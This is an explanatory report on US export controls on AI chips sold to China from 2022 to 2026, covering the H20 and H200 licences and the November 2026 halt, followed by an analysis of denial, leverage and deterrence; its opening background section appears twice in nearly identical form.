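# Selling performance-limited AI chips to a rival state and the deterrent value of export controls

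## The chips, the export rules and the sales to China since 2022

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. For much of that time, American firms, above all Nvidia, the world's leading supplier, could still lawfully sell Chinese customers weaker chips, either ones Nvidia had cut down to fit under the legal limit or older models that newer designs had overtaken. The term "performance-limited chip" covers both. People who agree that China should not have the best chips still disagree about these weaker ones, and that disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the chips do, how the licensing works and how many chips have reached China.

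### What an AI chip does

An AI chip carries out an enormous number of simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions, while an ordinary processor carries out a few complicated instructions at a time. This makes AI chips well suited to training and running advanced AI models, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Nearly all the work of training or running a model consists of multiplying and adding those numbers. Compute is the amount of such calculation that someone has available.

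Developers train a model by feeding it text, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusting its parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the chip uses them to produce an answer piece by piece. Developers pay the large cost of training before they have a product, while the cost of inference grows with every user. The line between the two has blurred because developers now also train models by having them attempt the same problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts, and much of that training is inference.

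Developers link thousands of chips together because a single chip would take too long to train a large model. Suppose training takes 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and each chip does 10^15 a second. One chip would need more than 300 years, while ten thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need less than twelve days.

In practice, chips never share the work perfectly. Each chip handles its own slice of the data or the model, and after each step the chips must exchange results over links called the interconnect before any of them can continue. When these links are slow, costly chips sit idle waiting for one another, and this tends to get worse as a developer adds more chips.

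Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its attached memory, and it matters most for inference. With the simplest model design, the chip has to read every parameter to produce each word of an answer. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 40 times a second, so it can write at most about 40 words a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Operators recover some of the loss by serving many users in the same pass, but reading speed often remains the limit.

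A designer can reduce one of these capabilities and leave the others almost intact. A weaker chip may therefore be poor at training but good at inference, or nearly as good as the original at both as long as the buyer does not need to link very many together. Nvidia has made more than one kind of weaker chip for China.

### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods and decides when an exporter needs a licence to send them to a particular destination. AI chips above certain performance thresholds need a licence to go to China. The controls still apply after a chip has left the United States, so a firm in a third country needs permission to send it on to China, and an owner needs permission to transfer it to someone else within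 the same country.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Few firms bother to apply, so the policy works as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one class of chips from the first policy to the second. It expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval, as it explained in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

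BIS can make such a change quickly because the 2018 act exempts its rules from the notice and public comment required for most American regulations. The January 2026 rule took effect two days after BIS announced it. Chip policy towards China has therefore changed direction several times in four years, sometimes within a few months.

### From the first rule to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips above a set performance level. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes this as the biggest shift in US policy on technology exports to China in decades. The rule covered the A100 and the H100, Nvidia's best chips at the time. The H100 is part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin.

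Nvidia responded with the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in the spring of 2023. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, which brought them under the limit, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers. In October 2023 the US government changed the limit to cover both. Reuters reported that the purpose was to stop designers from selling products engineered to fall just below the earlier thresholds. The new rule also covered companies headquartered in China that bought chips through operations abroad.

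Nvidia then designed the H20, a Hopper chip with much lower calculating speed but fast memory, and sold it in China from 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 would also need a licence, which stopped sales. That summer the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then customers had lost some interest. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, and the large orders it had hoped for never came. That October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was "100% out of China", where it had once held 95% of the market, according to CBS News's *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

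Up to this point, each chip on offer had been specially designed to stay under US export limits. On 8 December 2025, some weeks after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an ordinary Hopper chip that American companies also buy, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. US rules had kept the H200 out of China until that day, and it counted as limited only because Nvidia had better chips by then.

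The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's competing MI325X and less powerful chips. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the change, arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that these sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

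The new policy requires the exporter to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that chip factories will not divert capacity from them. Total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen the chips' users, including those who use them remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch before export. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, but BIS eased its policy only for exports from the United States, so the chips must go there for testing, where they are subject to a 25% tariff on arrival, before they can go to China.

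### Approved chips and delivered chips

The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data cited by Reuters. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That would allow a total of one million, which roughly agrees with the committee's figure.

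Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and by November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. By then the main obstacle was Beijing's restrictions on imports. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland.

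The firmest sales figure comes from Nvidia's own accounts, which report $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was up from $50 million a year earlier, but it was only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. The figure covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200, according to Financial Express.

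The revenue gives a rough upper estimate of the number of chips sold. Nvidia has not published a price, but at an assumed low price of $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips, a small fraction of the number Washington had approved. If the revenue had covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have sold for an implausibly low $4,000, so most of that stock cannot have been included in the quarter's China sales. The Hong Kong figure comes from press reports and the revenue from Nvidia's quarterly results. Until someone reconciles them, the revenue is the safer guide to what Chinese firms had bought.

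## The chips, the export rules and the sales to China since 2022

Export controls require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. For much of that time, American firms, above all Nvidia, the world's leading supplier, could still lawfully sell Chinese customers weaker chips. These were either chips that Nvidia had cut down to meet the legal limit or older models that newer designs had overtaken. The term performance-limited chip covers both. People who agree that China should not have the best chips still disagree about whether to sell it these, and understanding that disagreement requires some knowledge of what the chips do, how the licensing works and how many chips have reached Chinese buyers.

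### What an AI chip does

An ordinary processor carries out a few complicated instructions at a time, while an AI chip carries out an enormous number of simple ones at once, mostly multiplications and additions. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Nearly all the work of making or using a model consists of multiplying and adding those numbers. Compute is the amount of such calculation available to someone. It is scarce because only a few companies can make the chips, and because the chips depend on a special kind of fast memory that is also in short supply, according to ABC News in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

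Training creates the model. Developers feed it text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions, repeating this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model. The chip uses the fixed parameters to produce an answer piece by piece. Training is a large cost that a developer pays before it has a product, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. The two now overlap, because developers also train models by having them attempt the same problems many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference, and it makes up a good part of this kind of training.

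A rough calculation shows why developers link thousands of chips together. Suppose training a model takes 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and a single chip performs 10^15 a second. One chip would need more than 300 years to train the model, while ten thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need less than twelve days.

In practice, chips working together on a model never share the work perfectly. Each chip handles its own slice of the data or the model, and after each step the chips must exchange results over links called the interconnect before any of them can continue. When these links are slow, costly chips sit idle waiting for one another, and the problem tends to get worse with more chips.

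Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its attached memory, and it matters most for inference. In the simplest model design, the chip has to read every parameter to produce each word of an answer. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can read them all 40 times a second, so it can write at most about 40 words a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Operators can increase total output by serving many users in the same pass, but reading speed often remains the limit.

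A designer can reduce a chip's processing speed, memory bandwidth or interconnect speed and leave the other two almost unchanged. A "weaker" chip may therefore be poor at training but good at inference, or nearly as good as the original at both if the buyer does not need to link many together. Nvidia has made more than one kind of weaker chip for China.

### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers US export controls on AI chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it keeps a list of controlled goods and decides when an exporter needs a licence to send them to a given country. AI chips above certain performance thresholds need a licence to go to China. This still applies after a chip has left the United States, so a firm in a third country also needs permission to send it on to China.

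The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no default answer. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, since few firms bother to apply. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under that policy (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

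BIS can change its rules quickly. The 2018 act exempts them from the notice and public comment that most American regulations must go through, and the rule of January 2026 took effect two days after the agency announced it. As a result, chip policy towards China has changed direction several times in four years, once within a few months.

### From the first rule to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of chips above a set level of performance. The rules blocked sales of the A100 and the H100, then Nvidia's best chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in US policy on technology exports to China in decades. The H100 is part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin.

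Nvidia responded with the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in the spring of 2023. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with links between chips slowed enough to bring them under the limit. In October 2023 the US government changed the limit to cover both. According to Reuters, the change was meant to stop designers from selling products engineered to fall just short of the earlier thresholds. The same rule also covered companies headquartered in China that bought chips through operations abroad.

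Nvidia then designed the H20, a Hopper chip with much lower calculating speed but fast memory, and sold it in China from 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration declined to enforce it that May and formally replaced it only in November 2026.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 as well, which stopped sales to China. That summer it reversed itself and agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese customers were less interested. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, and the large orders it had hoped for never came. That October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was "100% out of China", where it had once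 held 95% of the market, as CBS News recalled in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

Until then, each chip on offer had been specially designed to stay under US export limits. On 8 December 2025, some weeks after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an ordinary Hopper chip that American companies also buy, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. US rules had previously kept the H200 out of China, and Nvidia had not reduced its performance. It counted as limited only because Nvidia had better chips by then.

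The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's competing MI325X and less powerful chips. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible Commerce Department under secretary, defended the change, arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that these sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

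BIS attached conditions to the new policy to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or divert chip factories' capacity from them. Total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips, including those who use them remotely.

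An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test samples before the chips leave. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, but BIS eased its policy only for exports from the United States, so the chips have to go there for testing before they can go to China. The US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

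The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data cited by Reuters. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips. That would allow the ten companies a total of one million, which roughly agrees with the committee's figure.

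H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July 2026, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and by November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

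The firmest figure for Nvidia's sales comes from its own accounts, which report $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was up from $50 million a year earlier, but only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter. Financial Express notes that the sum covers every licensed Hopper product and that Nvidia did not disclose how much came from the H200.

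The revenue allows a rough estimate of the number of chips sold. Nvidia has not published a price, but even at as little as $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000, a small fraction of what Washington had approved. Spread over the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, the same revenue comes to an implausibly low $4,000 each, so most of that stock probably did not enter the quarter's China sales. The Hong Kong figure comes from press reporting and the revenue from the company's published results, so until the two are reconciled, the revenue is the safer guide to what Chinese firms had bought.

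### The halt of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast for the coming quarter included none. The forecast alone was weak evidence that sales would stop, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China and then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips there. The plain statement that shipments had ended was new. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, called it a notable shift for a company that had spent years fighting for the right to do more business with Chinese customers.

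Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. One possible cause is Beijing's import restrictions, which Nvidia had already warned investors about in an August filing. Another is political pressure in Washington. Nvidia had changed its chief executive the week before, and on the day of Kress's statement it announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Nobody outside the company has the evidence to tell which explanation is right. A policy change in Beijing could restart the trade if the import restrictions caused the halt, but might do nothing if the cause was pressure in Washington.

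Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. In a written statement to Congress the following week, he accepted that national security must set some boundaries on chip sales and argued that America is stronger when its companies compete within them. He did not announce that shipments would resume, and *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 3 December 2026) does not report that they had.

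The American licensing policy for the H200 was still in place in late November, although Washington restricted chip sales that month to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept none going at all, but added that China would then make its own, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In a television interview that week, he suggested that Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

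Congress was considering three bills that would tighten China's access to chips or to the machines that make them, and the Senate Banking Committee had called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to appear on 17 December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. An economist told NDTV in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needed to negotiate "night and day" before the meeting to stop further controls. A licensed sale needs the consent of both governments and the company, and in the first days of December only Washington was still offering its consent.

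Supporters of selling China chips a generation or two behind the best argue that the sales preserve the American lead by keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology and taking customers from Chinese chipmakers. Opponents argue that the sales give up that lead by supplying computing power that China cannot yet produce itself, while it builds an industry that can.

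## What it means for export controls to deter a rival

Supporters and opponents of selling weaker chips to China both appeal to the deterrent value of export controls, but they often mean different things by it. Some mean denial, which is withholding chips to keep a capability from China or delay it. Others mean leverage, the ability to influence China by threatening to cut off chips it still receives. Supporters of sales often mean that a steady supply discourages China from building its own chip industry, because buying chips stays cheaper than making them. Some also hope that dependence on imported chips will discourage aggression, above all an attack on Taiwan. A single sale can serve one of these aims and damage another, so evidence cannot settle the argument until people say which aim they mean.

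In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling used the dictionary definition of "deter", which is to prevent someone from acting through fear of the consequences. Someone who makes a deterrent threat puts it in place and then waits, forever if possible. Schelling used "compellence" for a threat meant to make an opponent do something, which usually requires starting the punishment, setting a deadline and continuing until the opponent gives way. Either kind of threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe.

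Export controls deter a rival when it fears a consequence that it can avoid. Only leverage and discouraging aggression meet this standard. Denial does not, because a country that cannot buy a chip goes without it whatever it decides to do. Keeping imports cheap does not either, because it is an inducement rather than a threat.

### Denial

Denial succeeds if the rival has less compute, or gets it later, than it would have without the control. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. Denial can be working even while Chinese developers release better models every few months, if more chips would have let them do so sooner. It fails if the rival gets the same compute at about the same time and cost through smuggling, remote access or its own factories.

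Even the basic quantities are uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) gives two estimates of that year's output of Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs. Internal US government sources put capacity at 200,000, while others projected 700,000 or more by including parts that two obscure Chinese firms had illicitly obtained for Huawei from TSMC. Much of the difference came from this leak in the controls, so treating the higher number as a measure of Chinese manufacturing would make the controls seem to have withheld less than they did.

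Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that defenders of the controls have never shown what the controls slowed or what the United States gained. He points to the steady arrival of strong Chinese models. Those models do not show that denial has failed, for the reason above, but he is right that its defenders should estimate the delay. They should also name the capability they want to deny, because a control could keep a weapon from China's army without keeping Chinese companies from matching American chatbots, or the reverse.

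### Leverage

Leverage succeeds when the rival changes a decision because it fears losing the chips. The seller needs a clear demand, and the rival has to believe that the seller will keep supplying chips if it complies. If the seller cuts off the supply and the rival bears the loss without complying, leverage has failed, although the cut may still succeed as denial.

Schelling described a case from June 1945, when French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France intended to annex. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and de Gaulle withdrew his troops. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and Truman could resume them as soon as the troops left.

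Unlike an army's food and fuel, chips keep working for years after the seller stops delivering them. A threat to stop sales therefore puts only future purchases and support at risk, and the rival would feel their loss slowly. Remote access to chips gives the seller a faster threat, because the owner of a data centre can end it within a day.

The idea that trade gives one state power over another goes back to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert Hirschman, who later looked back on the book in *Beyond asymmetry*. The book traced this power to asymmetries in economic relations between countries. Both sides lose when trade stops, and the side that loses less can threaten the other.

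Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measured the power that trade gives one country over another. They compared how much each country in a pair depends on imports from the other in each sector, giving more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily replace. In data for 2001 to 2021, a rise of one standard deviation in one country's power over another was associated with 38% more engagement between the two in the following year, on average. Engagement ranges from offers to meet to military threats, and Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without that engagement. Their result is evidence that dependence brings countries to negotiate, but it does not show whether the stronger country gets its way.

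Their other main finding bears more directly on chips. They studied close elections that changed a country's foreign alignment, because other governments could not control the results. When such an election worsened relations with another country, that country increased its relative power, mostly by importing less from the newly hostile partner. If chips follow the same pattern, a seller will have less leverage when it is most likely to want it.

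Leverage also depends on what the rival can withhold in return. The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports Liu and Yang's finding that the United States has less trade power than its economic size suggests, while China has more. That finding covers trade as a whole, and the American position in advanced chips is much stronger, but China can retaliate with other goods. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and missiles. Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, later suggested that Washington had let the H20 back into China in return for magnets, although Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. If Lutnick was right, the deal could be described either as the United States obtaining magnets in exchange for a chip it had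 only just withheld, or as China forcing it to abandon a control.

Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks that run through a few hubs, such as the SWIFT interbank messaging system. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (their "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (their "chokepoint effect"). Advanced chips fit this description fairly well, because few companies can make them and American law reaches those companies abroad.

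Farrell and Newman also explain why such power weakens with use. Each use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to become more self-sufficient, which would make it less vulnerable. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government appears to have begun seriously reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips.

### Discouraging self-reliance

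Lutnick said the purpose of letting the H20 back in was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. The policy works if Nvidia wins orders that would otherwise have gone to Chinese chipmakers, and if those chipmakers then improve more slowly for lack of money and customers. Large sales alone do not show success, because when compute is scarce, Chinese companies may buy every American and Chinese chip on offer, in which case the imports displace nothing. The policy also fails if Beijing funds the domestic industry however few customers it has.

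Fear of a cut-off weakens the incentive to import, so reminders that Washington could stop the supply make Chinese chips more attractive to Chinese buyers. Suppose an imported chip costs 100 and an equally good domestic one costs 150, and that a buyer with no domestic supplier would lose 200 if imports stopped. Importing saves 50, so the buyer should switch once it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in four. A government that estimates the national loss at 1,000 should favor switching once the chance is above one in twenty. This may be partly why Beijing promotes Chinese chips to companies that would rather have Nvidia's.

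### Discouraging aggression

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, and a war there would probably stop production. One argument is that China would have another reason not to attack if it depended on those chips. Deterrence would succeed if China held back from an attack it would otherwise have made, at least partly to protect its chip supply. An attack would clearly show that deterrence had failed, but success would be hard to confirm, because China might never have planned to attack or something else might have deterred it.

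Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that for a threat of this kind to work, the pain must appear to depend on the victim's own behaviour. If the United States already withholds its AI chips in peacetime, China would not lose access to them by going to war. Continuing to supply chips gives China something to lose, but also strengthens it. *Credible Commitments*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this problem with a hypothetical American offer to give an enemy economic aid for every year it does not attack Western Europe. Such an offer could deter an attack, but it is harder to make work than a threat because the aid might strengthen the enemy enough to encourage one.

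Supporters of denial also hope to prevent war by keeping China's forces too weak to expect victory. The present trade in licensed chips does little to support either argument. Losing Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly sales of these chips would be minor compared with the other costs of a war over Taiwan, which would include sanctions and the loss of many ordinary chips that the AI controls do not cover.

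### Why the aims conflict

Suppose the seller's best chip has a speed of 100, the rival's best has a speed of 25, and the seller offers a chip in between. Denial depends on the gap between the offered chip and the seller's best, which is the performance the rival still goes without. Leverage depends on the gap between the offered chip and the rival's best, which is the performance the rival would lose if sales stopped. A chip of speed 50 gives 50 points of denial and 25 of leverage, while a chip of speed 75 gives 25 of denial and 50 of leverage. The two always add up to 75, so offering a faster chip adds as much leverage as it removes denial.

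A seller that freely exports its best chip denies its rival nothing, but if it exports no chips, it has no trade left to threaten to cut off. Schelling noted a similar limit on compellence, which may go on so long that the opponent has nothing left to lose. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the use of network power as gaining "a bargaining advantage", and a seller with no trade left to interrupt has given up that advantage. Chip speed is a crude measure of how much a rival would miss imports, since a rival that can make only a few chips of its own would miss imported ones even if they were no faster.

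Holding back the rival's own chipmaking eases the conflict, because it widens the whole range from 25 to 100. This is the argument for restricting chipmaking machines even while selling chips. Rhodium Group calls the restrictions on machines "foundational" controls, because they aim to limit China's production. It contrasts them with "transactional" controls, which Washington imposes to bargain, such as the restrictions on chip-design software introduced and then withdrawn during the 2025 trade talks. Triolo objects that the restrictions on machines have also made Chinese toolmakers stronger competitors. If so, the wider range may not last.

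The 2025 H20 ban does not fit easily into either category. Officials did not claim that it had been a bargaining move until they were lifting it. If Beijing did not know this before then, it could not have known what concession would end the ban.

Discouraging self-reliance also conflicts with denial and leverage. It works best when the imported chip is clearly better than the domestic one, cheap, and certain to keep arriving. Selling good chips at low prices weakens denial, and guaranteeing supply removes the threat of a cutoff, on which leverage depends.

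### Three ways to measure a lead

People usually judge denial by the lead it preserves, which can be measured as an absolute gap, a ratio or a time lag. The absolute gap is the seller's speed minus the rival's, and the ratio is the seller's speed divided by the rival's. The time lag is the number of months since the seller first had chips as fast as the rival's are now. The table starts with the same invented chips, on the assumption that the seller's best chip doubles in speed every year.

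| | Seller's best | Rival's best | Absolute gap | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 25 | 75 | 4 | 24 months |
| One year later, if the rival's speed doubles | 200 | 50 | 150 | 4 | 24 months |
| One year later, if the rival's speed triples | 200 | 75 | 125 | 2.7 | 17 months |

In the last row, the absolute gap has grown by two thirds even though the rival has been catching up. An official could cite the gap as proof that the controls work, and a critic could cite the lag as proof that they do not. The absolute gap is the least useful of the three measures because it widens almost automatically when speeds grow this fast. The time lag matters most if the lead is meant to gain time, for example to prepare defences against a new capability before the rival has it. The ratio matters more when two countries compete for the same customers or run their systems against each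 other.

The same three measures apply to a country's total compute and, less precisely, to its AI models. A country with a large lead in chips may have a small lead in models.

### As large a lead as possible, or a set distance

Jake Sullivan set out the Biden administration's aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the earlier "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the times. The country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He offered no condition under which China could regain the chips, so the aim was denial. He also praised the controls on Russia for imposing costs on an adversary and, over time, weakening its forces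 on the battlefield.

A lead of "a couple of generations" is roughly a time lag, and an observer can check whether the United States has kept it. A lead "as large as possible" has no defined measure or sufficient size, so officials can always justify another restriction and can never say that the policy has reached its goal. Triolo, who calls this aim the "Sullivan Doctrine", adds that the government never settled what counted as advanced. The 2022 rule set its threshold for advanced processors at the 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing processes, when leading factories had already moved on to the newer 7- and 5-nanometre processes.

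Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place". If Washington limits the chips it sells to a rival to a speed of 25 while the best American chip goes from 100 to 200, the ratio between them rises from 4 to 8 and the lag from 24 months to 36. The administration did not keep the limit fixed, and tightened it in October 2023. Once the rival's own chips exceed the limit, keeping it in place denies the rival only extra supply.

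"Sliding scale" has come to cover two different rules. Under the one Sullivan rejected, the permitted chip improved as America's best did, so the lag stayed about the same. The one that Rhodium Group saw emerging under Trump in 2025 follows Huawei, so that Nvidia can offer something competitive whenever Huawei improves. This second rule doesn't guarantee a lead, because if Huawei improved faster than Nvidia, the permitted chip would move steadily closer to the American frontier. Rhodium Group also pointed out that it rewards Chinese progress, since each advance at Huawei would push Washington to relax its limits further. Beijing would then have one more reason to support Huawei, so the rule would encourage Chinese self-reliance.

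### Three invented sales

Suppose the seller offers a chip with 10% of the frontier's speed and sets no limit on quantity. If frontier speed doubles every year, that chip is about 40 months behind. But a million of them match 100,000 frontier chips on paper, so the sale could give the buyer much of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it, unless slow chips work badly together. The sale would give the seller little leverage, because the buyer can stockpile chips before any cut-off, and for the same reason it would do little to discourage a planned attack. It would do most to discourage self-reliance, by taking routine work away from the buyer's domestic chipmakers, but it would still leave them the top of their home market, where they face no American competitor.

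Suppose the seller offers a chip with 90% of the frontier's speed, but only a single batch of 1,000. The sale would give up nearly all of the lead in speed per chip, cutting the lag to about two months, but it would provide very little total compute. The batch would need more than four months to train the example model described earlier, even if the chips shared the work perfectly. The sale would weaken denial mainly if a few fast chips are enough for some military purpose, or if Chinese engineers learn from taking them apart. It would give the seller no leverage, because there would be nothing more to withhold. The batch is also too small to take customers from Chinese chipmakers or to affect a decision about war.

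Finally, suppose the seller offers a two-year-old chip just as the rival's own best reaches the same speed. The sale would weaken denial only if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, because it would give the rival more chips but not faster ones. The seller would gain little leverage, since a cutoff would deprive the rival only of the extra chips, so the sale would also do little to discourage an attack. If Beijing lets the chips in, they could slow Chinese chipmakers by competing with them when they most need customers. The sale could also teach Beijing that catching up leads Washington to offer something better. Offering the same chip a year earlier, when it was twice as fast as anything the rival could make, would have given the seller more leverage, but the chip would then have been half as fast as the seller's best instead of a quarter.

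## How a chip is limited and how large the gap between generations is

A real AI chip has several speeds, unlike the invented chips in the earlier examples. American officials have limited each of three at some point since 2022: calculation, memory bandwidth and interconnect. How weak a performance-limited chip is depends on which of these its designer reduced and what the buyer wants to do with it.

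### How officials measure calculating speed

The main American limit applies to total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much a chip can calculate each second. A technical note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip could perform each second at its theoretical peak. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which chipmakers count as two operations, so the formula begins with a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, officials use the one that gives the highest score.

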